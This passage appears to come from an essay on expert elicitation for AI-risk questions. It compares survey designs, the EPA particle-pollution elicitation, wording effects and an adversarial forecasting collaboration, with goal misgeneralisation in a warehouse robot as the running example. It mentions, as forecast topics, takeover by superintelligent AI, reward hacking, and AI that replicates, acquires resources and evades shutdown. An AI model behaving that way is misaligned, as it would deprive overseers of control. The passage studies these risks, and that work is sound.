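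The most useful check compares people by how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. AI Impacts concludes that the 5% did not result from worried people answering in greater numbers, and this seems right. But if researchers who had thought little about the question give the same median as the whole group, the 5% probably does not come from any special knowledge that AI researchers have. It may be what an intelligent person writes to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

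Random sampling within a field cannot correct for how people came to join it. The AI Impacts surveys show roughly what authors at leading AI conferences believe, but we can't tell from the results whether those authors formed their beliefs by doing AI research or the field attracted people who already held them.

### What people take the question to mean

Some apparent disagreements between panels disappear once we read the questions. The surveys described so far asked about very different events.

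| Survey | What respondents judged | By when | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (AI specialists), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI did not do what its deployers intended | No date | 30% |
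| Saeri and colleagues, goals in conflict with human ones | Over 1 million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or comparable harm | 2030 | 17% |

The last figure is a mean and the others are medians. It is also for a future in which organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Saeri and colleagues also asked about a future with "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts, and the probability was 8 percentage points lower, at 9%.

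The Delphi panel gave a higher probability of catastrophe than the tournament's participants, and for a much nearer date, but its threshold was far lower. The tournament's definition required the deaths of about 800 million people, while a financial loss of $100 billion would meet the Delphi definition even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues had originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it after test users pointed out that some AI-related risks already cost more than that every year. Forecasts for 2030 in such tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Only asking both groups the same question would show how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the people.

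Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring 2026 FRI asked its expert panel about yet another event, a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. An expert who mainly fears that people will permanently lose control of their affairs without dying could give a low answer to FRI and a high one to AI Impacts.

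Small changes in a question's wording can produce large differences in estimates. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable. In the latest survey, researchers gave the first a 50% chance of happening by 2042 and the second a 50% chance by 2098, a gap of 56 years within a single profession. The organisers don't know why the gap is so large. If the dates had come from two different fields, most readers would have tried to explain the gap by differences between the fields.

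Survey results also depend on whether experts are asked to estimate a probability or name a concern. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. This is compatible with AI Impacts' median of 10%, because someone can believe a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about fraud or unemployment from day to day.

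In their written comments, some Delphi panellists considered AI with conflicting goals implausible because they did not think that AI systems have goals, a misunderstanding that bears directly on goal misgeneralisation. One wrote that harm would come from human values "imprinted into the model". Another doubted that current tools were advanced enough to create their own goals. Others took that heading to cover any system that competently does the wrong thing, and worried about AI agents attacking critical infrastructure.

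Goal misgeneralisation, as Shah and colleagues define it, requires only a pattern of behaviour. A panellist who took "its own goals" to mean something like inner wishes could therefore give a low probability while fully expecting robots to leave parcels by the door. The phrase probably affects estimates in some fields more than in others. A philosopher or psychologist may use "goal" for a mental state, while many machine-learning researchers use it for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise, so the groups' estimates could differ only because they use the word differently.

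Saeri and colleagues left an item on the welfare of AI systems out of their main charts because some panellists judged harm to the systems while others judged harm to people. On another item, about AI that works less well for some groups of people, a panellist asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Someone estimating what goal misgeneralisation causes must make the same choice. Organisers can discover such problems beforehand by asking a few people to think aloud as they answer. AI Impacts and Saeri and colleagues both did this, but these examples show that testing does not catch every problem.

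### Estimates of outcomes instead of mechanisms

Most of these surveys asked how likely a bad outcome was. Very few asked what would produce it, and an answer to the first question provides little information about the second. Suppose that two experts each give a probability of 0.17 for a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralisation is common in advanced systems | 0.90 | 0.20 |
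| It leads to a catastrophe, if it is common | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In this invented example, the experts agree on the outcome but disagree completely about the mechanism. An engineer setting a prior for the warehouse robot would need the figure in the first row, but the published figure would be the one in the last row. The reverse can also happen, when experts agree that misgeneralisation is common but disagree about whether society would notice it in time.

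The Delphi study comes closer to a mechanism than most, because its description of AI with conflicting goals names goal misgeneralisation. But it also names reward hacking as another way people might introduce the problem during development, so the 17% covers both, along with any other way of producing a misaligned system. We also can't infer from the fall to 9% which cause the panel considered easier to fix. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations short, so different panellists may have imagined different policies. They also point out that a risk with a high starting estimate has more room to fall.

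The study's supplement counts the panellists by region, gender, type of employer (102 worked at universities and 12 in government) and chosen subjects. It does not give estimates by discipline, so we don't know whether the computer scientists gave higher probabilities than the lawyers or psychologists. Even the counts by chosen subject are hard to use for comparing professions, because most people claimed several subjects and nobody tested their knowledge of any of them.

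In the latest AI Impacts survey, 46% of researchers said a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals was a cause for substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 83% said the same about AI making false information easier to spread. Concern combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so the 46% is not a probability. "Wrongly set" could also mean either reward misspecification or goal misgeneralisation.

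Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed safety researchers about causes in more detail. They asked for the overall risk, and also asked the researchers to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and divide their probability among several scenarios. These included a takeover by a superintelligent system, a gradual loss of influence to AI systems that seek it, and a war that AI made worse. The researchers disagreed widely, and no scenario received clearly more probability than the others. People who share a concern about AI may therefore have quite different disasters in mind.

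However, the scenarios describe how a catastrophe would unfold, and most are compatible with several faults in training. For example, either goal misgeneralisation or reward misspecification could lead to a takeover by a superintelligent system. The answers are also conditional on a catastrophe having occurred, so the proportions could be very different among ordinary failures. Since the respondents all came from the same community, the survey could not compare that community with other fields.

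None of these surveys asked several professions for the probability that goal misgeneralisation caused a particular failure, or for the share of failures to which it contributes. Organisers could ask trainers, interpretability researchers, psychologists, safety engineers and forecasters to judge the same precisely worded statement, such as the one about moving the shelves in 10% of the robot's training buildings. Asking everyone to restate the hypothesis before answering would show whether they understood it differently. Inviting a random sample from each profession, and following up with those who did not reply, would limit self-selection into the survey, though not into the profession. The organisers could then show everyone the same training records. If the groups disagreed because they knew different things, their estimates should move closer together. Until someone does this, we cannot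 say whether interpretability researchers find goal misgeneralisation more plausible than safety engineers do, or by how much.

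## Asking the questions

Asking five professions about the same statement is only useful if everyone understands it in the same way and the numbers reflect what they believe. Air-pollution research has a well-documented example of how to meet both conditions when the cause itself is in doubt. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) describes interviews in which twelve experts said how likely they thought it was that fine particles in the air kill people, and how many deaths cleaner air would prevent.

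EPA needed these numbers because avoided early deaths made up 85 to 95% of the monetary benefits it reported for its air-pollution rules. Long-term studies of large groups of people had found higher death rates where the air contained more fine particles, but another factor, such as a different pollutant, might have explained the association. The consulting firm Industrial Economics ran the elicitation.

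### Before the interview

Industrial Economics counted publications to find 32 leading researchers on particles and health, and asked them to nominate experts. It divided the researchers into four groups with different instructions. For example, one group had to name the people who knew the long-term studies best, and another the people who had contributed most to understanding the biological mechanisms. The nine experts recruited this way were mostly epidemiologists, so the firm added three from a list of specialists in toxicology, biology and medicine. Eight of the final twelve had been among the 32 researchers, although nobody could nominate themselves.

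The project team spent 16 months writing the questions. It discussed a draft with more than 30 scientists and rehearsed the interview with two EPA researchers who were not on the panel. The rehearsals showed that people confused the question of whether particles cause deaths with the question of whether there is a threshold concentration below which they do no harm.

One check on a question's wording is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew everything could answer it without asking for more information. The main question was by what percentage yearly deaths among American adults would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. That question passes, but "Did the robot fail because of goal misgeneralisation?" would not, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which definition of goal misgeneralisation to use.

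At least two weeks before the interview, each expert received the questions, more than 150 papers, data on air quality and health, and advice on common errors in judging probabilities. The organisers also held a one-day workshop, which three of the twelve experts could not attend. The others practised stating probabilities and debated the evidence, and the organisers told them not to aim for consensus.

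### Eight hours of questions

Each interview took about eight hours and had two interviewers, one who specialised in elicitation and one who specialised in exposure to particles. They spent roughly half the time on the evidence before asking for any estimate of deaths. The expert wrote each possible source of error on a card, then sorted the cards by how much each might have distorted the main studies. The interviewers also asked about evidence for the opposite view, so that the expert had to adjust an opinion or explain why that evidence was unconvincing.

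The interviewers came to the causal question after most of this discussion. They first asked what sort of evidence would persuade the expert that an association was causal, and many experts mentioned considerations from Hill's list. The interviewers then asked for a best estimate and a range for the probability that particles cause deaths at concentrations found in the United States.

Ten of the twelve experts gave best estimates of 90% or more, including one of 100%. The other two gave 70% and 35%. The expert who gave 35%, whom EPA calls Expert K, gave a range of 5 to 50%. He thought the long-term studies might not have fully allowed for smoking, and he objected that nobody had measured how much pollution individual people breathed in.

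The experts' words were a poor guide to their numbers. Expert J called a causal relationship "pretty likely" and gave 99%, while Expert G said that the science "strongly suggests" one and gave 70%. A reader who saw only the words would probably have thought Expert G was more confident.

Some experts also struggled to distinguish probability from statistical confidence. Scientists often treat a result as established once it reaches 95% confidence, so these experts felt they were contradicting themselves when they called the relationship established but gave it a probability of 95%, which left a 5% chance that it did not exist. Machine-learning researchers may have the same difficulty if they were trained to accept or reject hypotheses.

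### Joining the cause to the size of its effect

The experts next estimated the size of the effect by giving the values that they thought it had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. Seven assumed that particles do cause deaths, and kept the probability of causation separate. Their middle estimates ranged from a 0.4% to a 2.0% fall in deaths for each microgram. The other five included their doubts about causation in their estimates, and their middle estimates ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%.

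For an expert who kept the two separate, the expected effect is the probability of causation multiplied by the average effect if the relationship is causal. Four of the seven used symmetrical curves, whose middle value is also their average:

| Expert | Probability that particles cause deaths | Fall in deaths per microgram, if they do | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.99 | 2.0% | 1.98% |
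| I | 0.95 | 1.3% | 1.24% |
| G | 0.70 | 1.0% | 0.70% |
| K (above 16 micrograms) | 0.35 | 0.7% | 0.25% |

If particles cause deaths, Expert E's estimate of the effect is about three times Expert K's. Including their doubts about causation makes it eight times as high. Asking only about the size of the effect would have missed much of the disagreement.

This multiplication is valid if the expert really supposed the relationship to be causal when stating the size, because the effect is then zero if there is no causation and follows the stated curve if there is. EPA notes that the multiplication assumes the two judgements are independent, but that assumption is unnecessary in this case. If the expert's doubts about causation also lowered the stated size, the calculation counts those doubts twice. EPA gives a different reason for Expert K's low estimate of 0.7%, which might look like an example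 of this double counting. Most experts thought that a major study underestimated the effect, for example because it included too few people with little education, and K did not adjust for this.

It is harder to tell what the five experts who combined the two judgements meant. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of no causation should give a 5% probability to an effect of exactly zero. Expert A gave causation a probability of 95%, but described the effect with a smooth bell curve, which gives an effect of exactly zero no probability.

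### What the reviewers criticised

*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) collects six reviews of a draft, and all six reviewers praised the work highly. John Evans, who wrote one of the warmest reviews, disclosed that he had supervised the doctorate of one of the interviewers and had consulted for Industrial Economics, but reviewers without such ties reached similar verdicts.

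The most important criticism was that the causal question was too general. Douglas Crawford-Brown argued that an expert could be almost certain that particles kill at some high enough concentration and still doubt that they do at ordinary levels. He suggested asking for a separate probability at each level of exposure. Expert L's answers support him, since L gave a probability of 99% for concentrations above 10 micrograms and 75% for lower ones. For the same reason, a question about goal misgeneralisation should specify the systems and situations it covers.

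The reviewers disagreed about letting experts choose between the two answer formats. Dave Stieb wanted everyone to state the probability of causation separately, because nobody can extract it from a combined answer. Evans was uneasy about separating the two judgements at all. Crawford-Brown liked the choice, but would have had some experts answer in both formats to test whether they distinguished them. For AI failures, Stieb's solution seems best, because an engineer needs to know whether an expert doubts that the mechanism exists or thinks it matters little.

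Warner North objected to the choice of experts. People who publish the most on a health hazard may be more inclined to believe in it, and he would have liked at least one well-known sceptic. The panel did include Expert K, but the panel's average answer could still be too high.

Several reviewers also examined how certain the experts were. EPA reports that the experts' ranges were nearly always wider than the statistical margins of the most influential studies, and counts this as a success. Crawford-Brown found them only marginally wider and thought they were too narrow, because the statistical margins leave out problems such as confounding. Granger Morgan noticed that the expert with the narrowest range had cited the fewest studies in the discussion, while the two with the widest had cited nine and ten. This pattern would be consistent with overconfidence, but twelve people are too few to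 prove anything.

Morgan also found that Expert B's percentiles implied a curve with two humps, which B probably did not intend. Organisers should therefore draw the curve, describe its shape in words, and ask the expert whether it matches what they believe.

### How much the experts should hear from each other

The EPA interviewed its experts separately because some research suggested that discussion makes people more overconfident, and because it did not want one person to dominate the discussion. It admits that this research is limited. Most comparisons of elicitation methods used almanac questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and found little difference between them.

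The experts met again afterwards. They saw everyone's answers labelled with random letters, discussed the differences, and could then revise their answers privately if they gave reasons. Four did, but only one of them changed his estimate of the effect's size. Mansfield and Patil report Stieb's concern that persuasive experts might sway the others whether or not they were right, but the small number of revisions suggests this hardly happened.

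The Delphi method, which the 2026 survey of AI risks used, is practical for hundreds of people, and because the answers are anonymous, nobody can defer to a famous colleague. However, people may move towards the group's median simply because it is the median, and their agreement can then be mistaken for knowledge.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, a facilitator works with a small group of experts. The experts write down their own judgements, compare and discuss them, and then agree on one distribution. This distribution is supposed to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The discussion makes people explain their reasons, but a confident speaker can still influence the result, and the agreed distribution may hide the view of someone like Expert K.

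The IDEA protocol is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts make a private estimate, see everyone's answers without names, discuss them, and make a second private estimate. The organisers then average the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree.

| Method | Protection against group influence | Protection against overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual interviews, as at EPA | Experts answer before seeing other answers, and revise in private | Interviewers ask for the extremes first and raise opposing evidence |
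| Delphi | Answers stay anonymous throughout | None built in, though organisers can ask for ranges |
| SHELF | Experts write down their own judgements before the discussion, and a facilitator manages it | Experts give the lowest and highest plausible values first |
| IDEA | Both estimates are private | Experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then their confidence in the range |

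Asking for the extremes first helps because people who start with a central estimate tend to stay too close to it. In IDEA's last question, the organisers ask how confident each expert is that the truth lies within their range, so that they can make the ranges comparable. For example, they can widen the range of an expert who is only 60% confident to match those of experts who were 80% confident. They leave this question out when the experts are estimating the probability of a single event.

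For goal misgeneralisation, EPA's combination of separate interviews, discussion and private revision seems the best choice for a small panel. An interviewer would probably have noticed within minutes that some panellists in the 2026 Delphi study misunderstood what "goals" meant. But each expert takes up a day of at least three people's time, so IDEA would be more practical with 50 experts.

### How the wording changes the answer

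Investigators can ask how likely an effect is given a cause, which is a predictive question, or how likely it is that the cause produced a given effect, which is a diagnostic question. In *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, Shou and Smithson (2015) tested whether the choice of question matters.

In one of their experiments, 100 people recruited online looked at results from an invented laboratory test. In one version, a gene was on in 4 of 16 DNA strands that had not been exposed to a protein, and in 12 of 16 that had been exposed. Some people estimated how likely the protein was to turn on a gene that was off. Others were asked to imagine a strand whose gene was on after exposure, and to estimate how likely it was that the protein was the cause.

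Both questions have the same answer if the protein never turns a gene off. Without exposure, 12 of the 16 genes would be off, and the protein would turn on 8 of them. With exposure, 12 genes are on, and 8 of them would otherwise have been off. The answer is two-thirds either way, but people gave higher and more uniform answers to the diagnostic question. Shou and Smithson report an odds ratio of 1.17, which would raise an answer of 0.60 to about 0.64.

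With other numbers, the two questions have different correct answers. If the gene were on in 4 of 16 unexposed strands and 8 of 16 exposed ones, the protein would turn the gene on in 4 of the 12 strands where it would otherwise be off, or a third, but would be responsible for 4 of the 8 exposed strands where it was on, or half. Organisers who ask one panel a predictive question and another a diagnostic one could therefore get different answers even if both panels reasoned perfectly.

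In another experiment, some people answered a diagnostic question that did not say whether the strand had been exposed. Their answers were lower and more varied than those of people who knew it had been exposed, and rose with how likely they thought exposure was (correlation 0.48). Similarly, if organisers ask whether fixed shelves caused a robot's failure without saying whether the shelves were fixed in training, each expert will have to guess whether they were.

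These were members of the public who received at most 50 cents for judging imaginary genes. Experts who spend a day on a subject they know may be less sensitive to wording. The effects on the average answer were also small compared with the gap between Expert K's 35% and Expert E's 99%. But using the same wording for everyone takes no extra work and removes one possible explanation for a disagreement.

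### Confidence in a cause and the strength of the cause

The question "How likely is it that goal misgeneralisation causes these failures?" is ambiguous in another way. One expert may give their confidence that it causes any of the failures, while another may give the share of failures it causes. These two answers can be very different. For example, a large enough drug trial could make doctors 99% sure that a drug works, even if it helps only 3% of patients.

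Shou and Smithson tested questions about likelihood and strength on 73 American adults. Each person saw the same evidence about genes and answered "how likely" it was that a protein was responsible and "how strong" the relationship was. The average answers did not differ significantly. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, so this does not prove that people confused likelihood with strength. But it gives organisers no reason to assume that changing the wording is enough to make people distinguish them.

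In at least some cases, the EPA experts distinguished their confidence that particles cause deaths from their estimates of the size of the effect. Expert L was surer than Expert I that particles cause deaths at higher concentrations (99% against 95%), but his middle estimate of the effect was smaller (1.0% against 1.3%). The experts had answered separate questions about the two after hours of discussion.

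### Evidence the expert has already seen

Organisers usually approach experts after a failure, when the experts have already read the logs and the relevant papers, so the priors they state may be posteriors.

The philosopher Clark Glymour described the theoretical side of this problem in 1980. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists consider this strong evidence for his theory. However, Bayes's rule seems to imply that it was no evidence at all. If people are already certain of the evidence E, its probability is 1, whether or not they assume the hypothesis H:

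$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}=\frac{1\times P(H)}{1}=P(H)$$

The probability of H is therefore the same before and after. Philosophers still disagree about the solution, but organisers mainly need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose an engineer would have given goal misgeneralisation a probability of 0.20 before reading the robot's logs, and the logs have a likelihood ratio of 6. After reading them, the engineer's probability is 0.60. If the organisers record 0.60 as the prior and then apply the ratio of 6 again, they get odds of 9, or a probability of 0.90.

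The EPA experts gave their probabilities in 2006, after several important new studies had come out. In a pilot two years earlier, three of five experts put the probability of causation at 40 to 50%, and the other two at 80 to 90%. EPA attributes the higher figures in 2006 mainly to the new research, though it accepts that the change of panel may also have contributed. An analyst who used the 2006 probabilities as priors and then updated them on those studies would repeat the engineers' mistake of counting the same evidence twice.

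One option is to name the evidence the expert should set aside, for example, "Use the training records, but ignore everything that happened in the new building." This is hard to do. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a historical episode had ended and asked them to answer as if they did not know. They still gave the actual ending a higher probability than people who had not been told.

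The organisers can instead calculate the engineer's prior from their present belief. If the engineer now gives goal misgeneralisation a probability of 0.60, the odds are 1.5. If they also think the logs are six times as probable under goal misgeneralisation as otherwise, dividing 1.5 by 6 gives prior odds of 0.25, or a prior probability of 0.20. But this depends on the engineer's estimate of the likelihood ratio, which may be no more reliable than a remembered prior.

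If the failure is recent and the company holds the logs, it can ask experts for their probabilities before they see the logs. This gives a prior that the logs have not influenced. It does not work for a famous result such as the CoinRun experiment, because anyone qualified to judge goal misgeneralisation probably knows the result already.

The most reliable choice is usually to use the expert's present belief as the prior for the next experiment. Nobody has seen that experiment's results yet, so the expert doesn't have to pretend not to know them. The organisers only need to record the date and what the expert had read. They can't then measure how much the old evidence should have persuaded people, but an engineer deciding whether to run an experiment rarely needs to know that.

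### A script for goal misgeneralisation

Suppose that the warehouse robot's manufacturer has sold many such robots, all trained in buildings with shelves beside the entrance. It has records of 200 parcels that the robots failed to shelve during their first month in new buildings. It wants to know what share of these failures goal misgeneralisation accounts for, which is a different question from whether it ever occurs or whether it caused one particular failure. Each expert has studied the training records, the reward function and the logs. An interviewer could then ask:

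> 1. What would it mean to you for these robots to have misgeneralised their goal?
> 2. We will say that a robot misgeneralised its goal if it was able to shelve the parcel but competently did something else with it that would have received less reward in training. Is anything unclear?
> 3. Based on everything you have read so far, what is the best evidence for and against goal misgeneralisation having contributed to these failures?
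> 4. Imagine that the shelves had stood away from the entrance in 10% of the training buildings, with everything else about the training unchanged. How likely is it that this would have prevented at least 2 of the 200 failures by preventing goal misgeneralisation? Give the lowest and highest probabilities you find reasonable, then your best estimate.
> 5. Now suppose you learn that it would have prevented at least 2 failures in this way. How many would it have prevented? Give the smallest and largest plausible numbers, then divide 100% among the possibilities.
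> 6. Here is the total that your answers imply. Does it match what you believe? If not, which answer would you change?

The minimum of 2 failures in question 4 keeps experts from answering "almost certainly" just because anything might happen once. Experts answer the question about confidence before they reach question 5, which is about strength.

In an invented case, an expert answers question 4 with 0.4. For question 5, the expert gives a 30% chance of 20 failures, a 40% chance of 60, and a 30% chance of 100. The average is 60 failures, or 30% of the 200. If M means that the mechanism operates in the sense of question 4, and we count the share as zero when it does not, then

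$$E(\text{share})=P(M)\times E(\text{share}\mid M)=0.4\times 0.30=0.12$$

The expected share is 12%, or 24 failures. Counting a single possible failure as zero could lower the total by at most 0.6 of a failure. The full answer contains more information:

| Failures prevented | Probability if the mechanism operates | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| None, or too few to count | 0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
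| 60 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The expert's figure of 24 failures is an average. Most likely the new training would have prevented none, but it might have prevented 60 or even 100. A colleague who gave the mechanism a probability of 0.8 and an expected share of 15% would also arrive at 12%. The first expert would learn a lot from an experiment that only tested whether the mechanism operates. The colleague is already fairly sure that it does, and would learn more from measuring its share.

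The most likely mistake is forgetting the supposition in question 5. An expert who believes the overall share is 12% might repeat that figure instead of answering 30%. Multiplying 12% by 0.4 would give 4.8%, or about 10 failures instead of 24. The expert has a chance to notice that the total is too low when the interviewer reads it out in question 6.

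## Finding out why experts disagree

Two experts can give nearly the same probability while disagreeing about both the prior and the evidence. Suppose two engineers investigate the warehouse robot. The first has a prior of 0.05 for goal misgeneralisation, but thinks the robot's logs are ten times as probable if the robot misgeneralised as if it did not. The second has a prior of 0.50, but thinks the same logs are half as probable if the robot misgeneralised as if it did not. By Bayes's rule, their final probabilities are 0.34 and 0.33, so a survey that asked only for those would not reveal the disagreement.

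Combining each prior with each reading of the logs exposes the disagreement:

| | Logs 10 to 1 in favour | Logs 2 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.05 | 0.34 (first engineer) | 0.03 |
| Prior of 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.33 (second engineer) |

If the engineers learned that the logs came from a different robot, they would go back to 0.05 and 0.50 and disagree again.

Odds make it possible to say how much of a disagreement comes from each source. Write O for an engineer's odds and LR for the likelihood ratio that the engineer gives the logs. Then

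$$\frac{O_1^{\text{after}}}{O_2^{\text{after}}}=\frac{O_1^{\text{before}}}{O_2^{\text{before}}}\times\frac{LR_1}{LR_2}=\frac{1}{19}\times 20\approx 1.05$$

The second engineer's prior odds are 19 times the first's, and the first engineer's likelihood ratio is 20 times the second's, so the two differences almost cancel. The same calculation can explain why other experts reach very different conclusions, but only if somebody has asked them for their priors and likelihood ratios separately.

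### Separating the sources

A likelihood ratio can hide a further disagreement, because it depends on what the expert thinks happened if the hypothesis is false. An interviewer should therefore ask for both of the probabilities in the ratio. Suppose both engineers give the logs a probability of 0.40 if the robot misgeneralised, but if it did not, the first gives them 0.04 and the second 0.80. The first is thinking of a damaged sensor, which would rarely make a robot set parcels down neatly by the door, while the second is thinking of a faulty reward, which often would.

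The interviewer can now ask both engineers how probable the logs would be if the sensor were damaged, and how probable they would be if the reward were faulty. If the engineers agree on both probabilities, they interpret the logs the same way and disagree about which explanation was more probable before they saw the logs.

Experts may also have answered different questions. Asking them to restate the hypothesis catches some of these cases, but people often repeat a definition accurately and then apply it differently. Describing a few borderline robots and asking whether each one misgeneralised its goal helps reveal these differences. One robot might have been unable to reach the shelves, for example, and another might have received full reward in training for leaving parcels by the door. If one expert says 0.80 and another 0.30, and the first drops to 0.35 after agreeing to exclude robots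 that could not reach the shelves, nearly all of the gap came from different readings of the hypothesis.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The most thorough attempt to trace a disagreement about AI in this way was an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with clashing models work together to design studies that test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). The project was a follow-up to the Institute's Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament had not materially moved either side.

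*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the project, and *Risk Analysis* later published Rosenberg and Karger's article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and all had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected this group to put the chance above 10%, and found many of its members through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The size of the gap between the groups was therefore partly a result of recruitment.

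Every participant estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse so severe that the world's population stayed below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk.

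| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to take the subject seriously. The five-point fall in the median is therefore poor evidence that the sceptics' arguments persuaded anyone.

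Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two sides had misunderstood each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each side's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other side had written. This makes a basic misunderstanding unlikely. It is weaker evidence that they understood each other deeply, since someone can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

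### Looking for questions that would change minds

The participants' main task was to find cruxes. In this project, these were questions that would be answered soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers were expected to change people's estimates for 2100 the most. The participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas together. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and chose four for about an hour's work.

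For each question, participants stated how likely the event was and what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the estimate if it did not happen. If C is the event and U the catastrophe,

$$P(U\mid \text{not }C)=\frac{P(U)-P(C)\,P(U\mid C)}{1-P(C)}$$

Suppose someone thinks the catastrophe has a 25% chance and the event a 20% chance, and would lower their estimate for the catastrophe to 6.2% if the event happened. If it didn't happen, they would have to raise that estimate to 29.7%, because the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. The formula also exposes contradictions. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 10% chance can't give a 20% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 60%, because those two numbers alone imply at least a 12% chance of catastrophe. The organisers discarded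 13 forecasts, 2% of the total, because they were incoherent.

The two groups would learn from very different events. The table gives their median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not show any single person's estimates.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
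|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

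Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues reasonably think participants treated this as a sign that strong new evidence would have appeared. But the median sceptic would ignore a change of mind by alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the intended aims. An opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who doesn't trust the person giving it, so an interviewer who asks only about the evidence may miss a disagreement about whom to trust.

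Several popular topics had little effect on people's estimates. The median person in each group would not change their estimate at all if American economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before release.

The last question in the table was the best one for bringing the groups together. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report those findings by the end of 2030. The calculation for a typical pair shows that even this question would do little to bring their views together. Rosenberg and colleagues call the sceptic in this pair Blake and the concerned participant Yael.

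| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators found the abilities, Yael and Blake would disagree more than they do now, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more. The gap would shrink only if evaluators found nothing. If the combined probability of a positive finding is 22%, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%.

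The 5% is for a single question, and no question could be expected to move the sceptics far. A sceptic whose probability is 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%. If one question about the near future could settle most of the dispute, the two groups would probably have found it already. Several surprises together might explain more of the gap, but the organisers did not ask what people would believe after them.

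### When the same event points both ways

The collaboration also asked whether the world's economic output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a median probability of 43% and the sceptics 2%. The participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of catastrophe, eight would lower it, and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI systems, while others thought it would be a sign of more dangerous systems to come. Both opinions occurred in both groups, so even people with similar estimates drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

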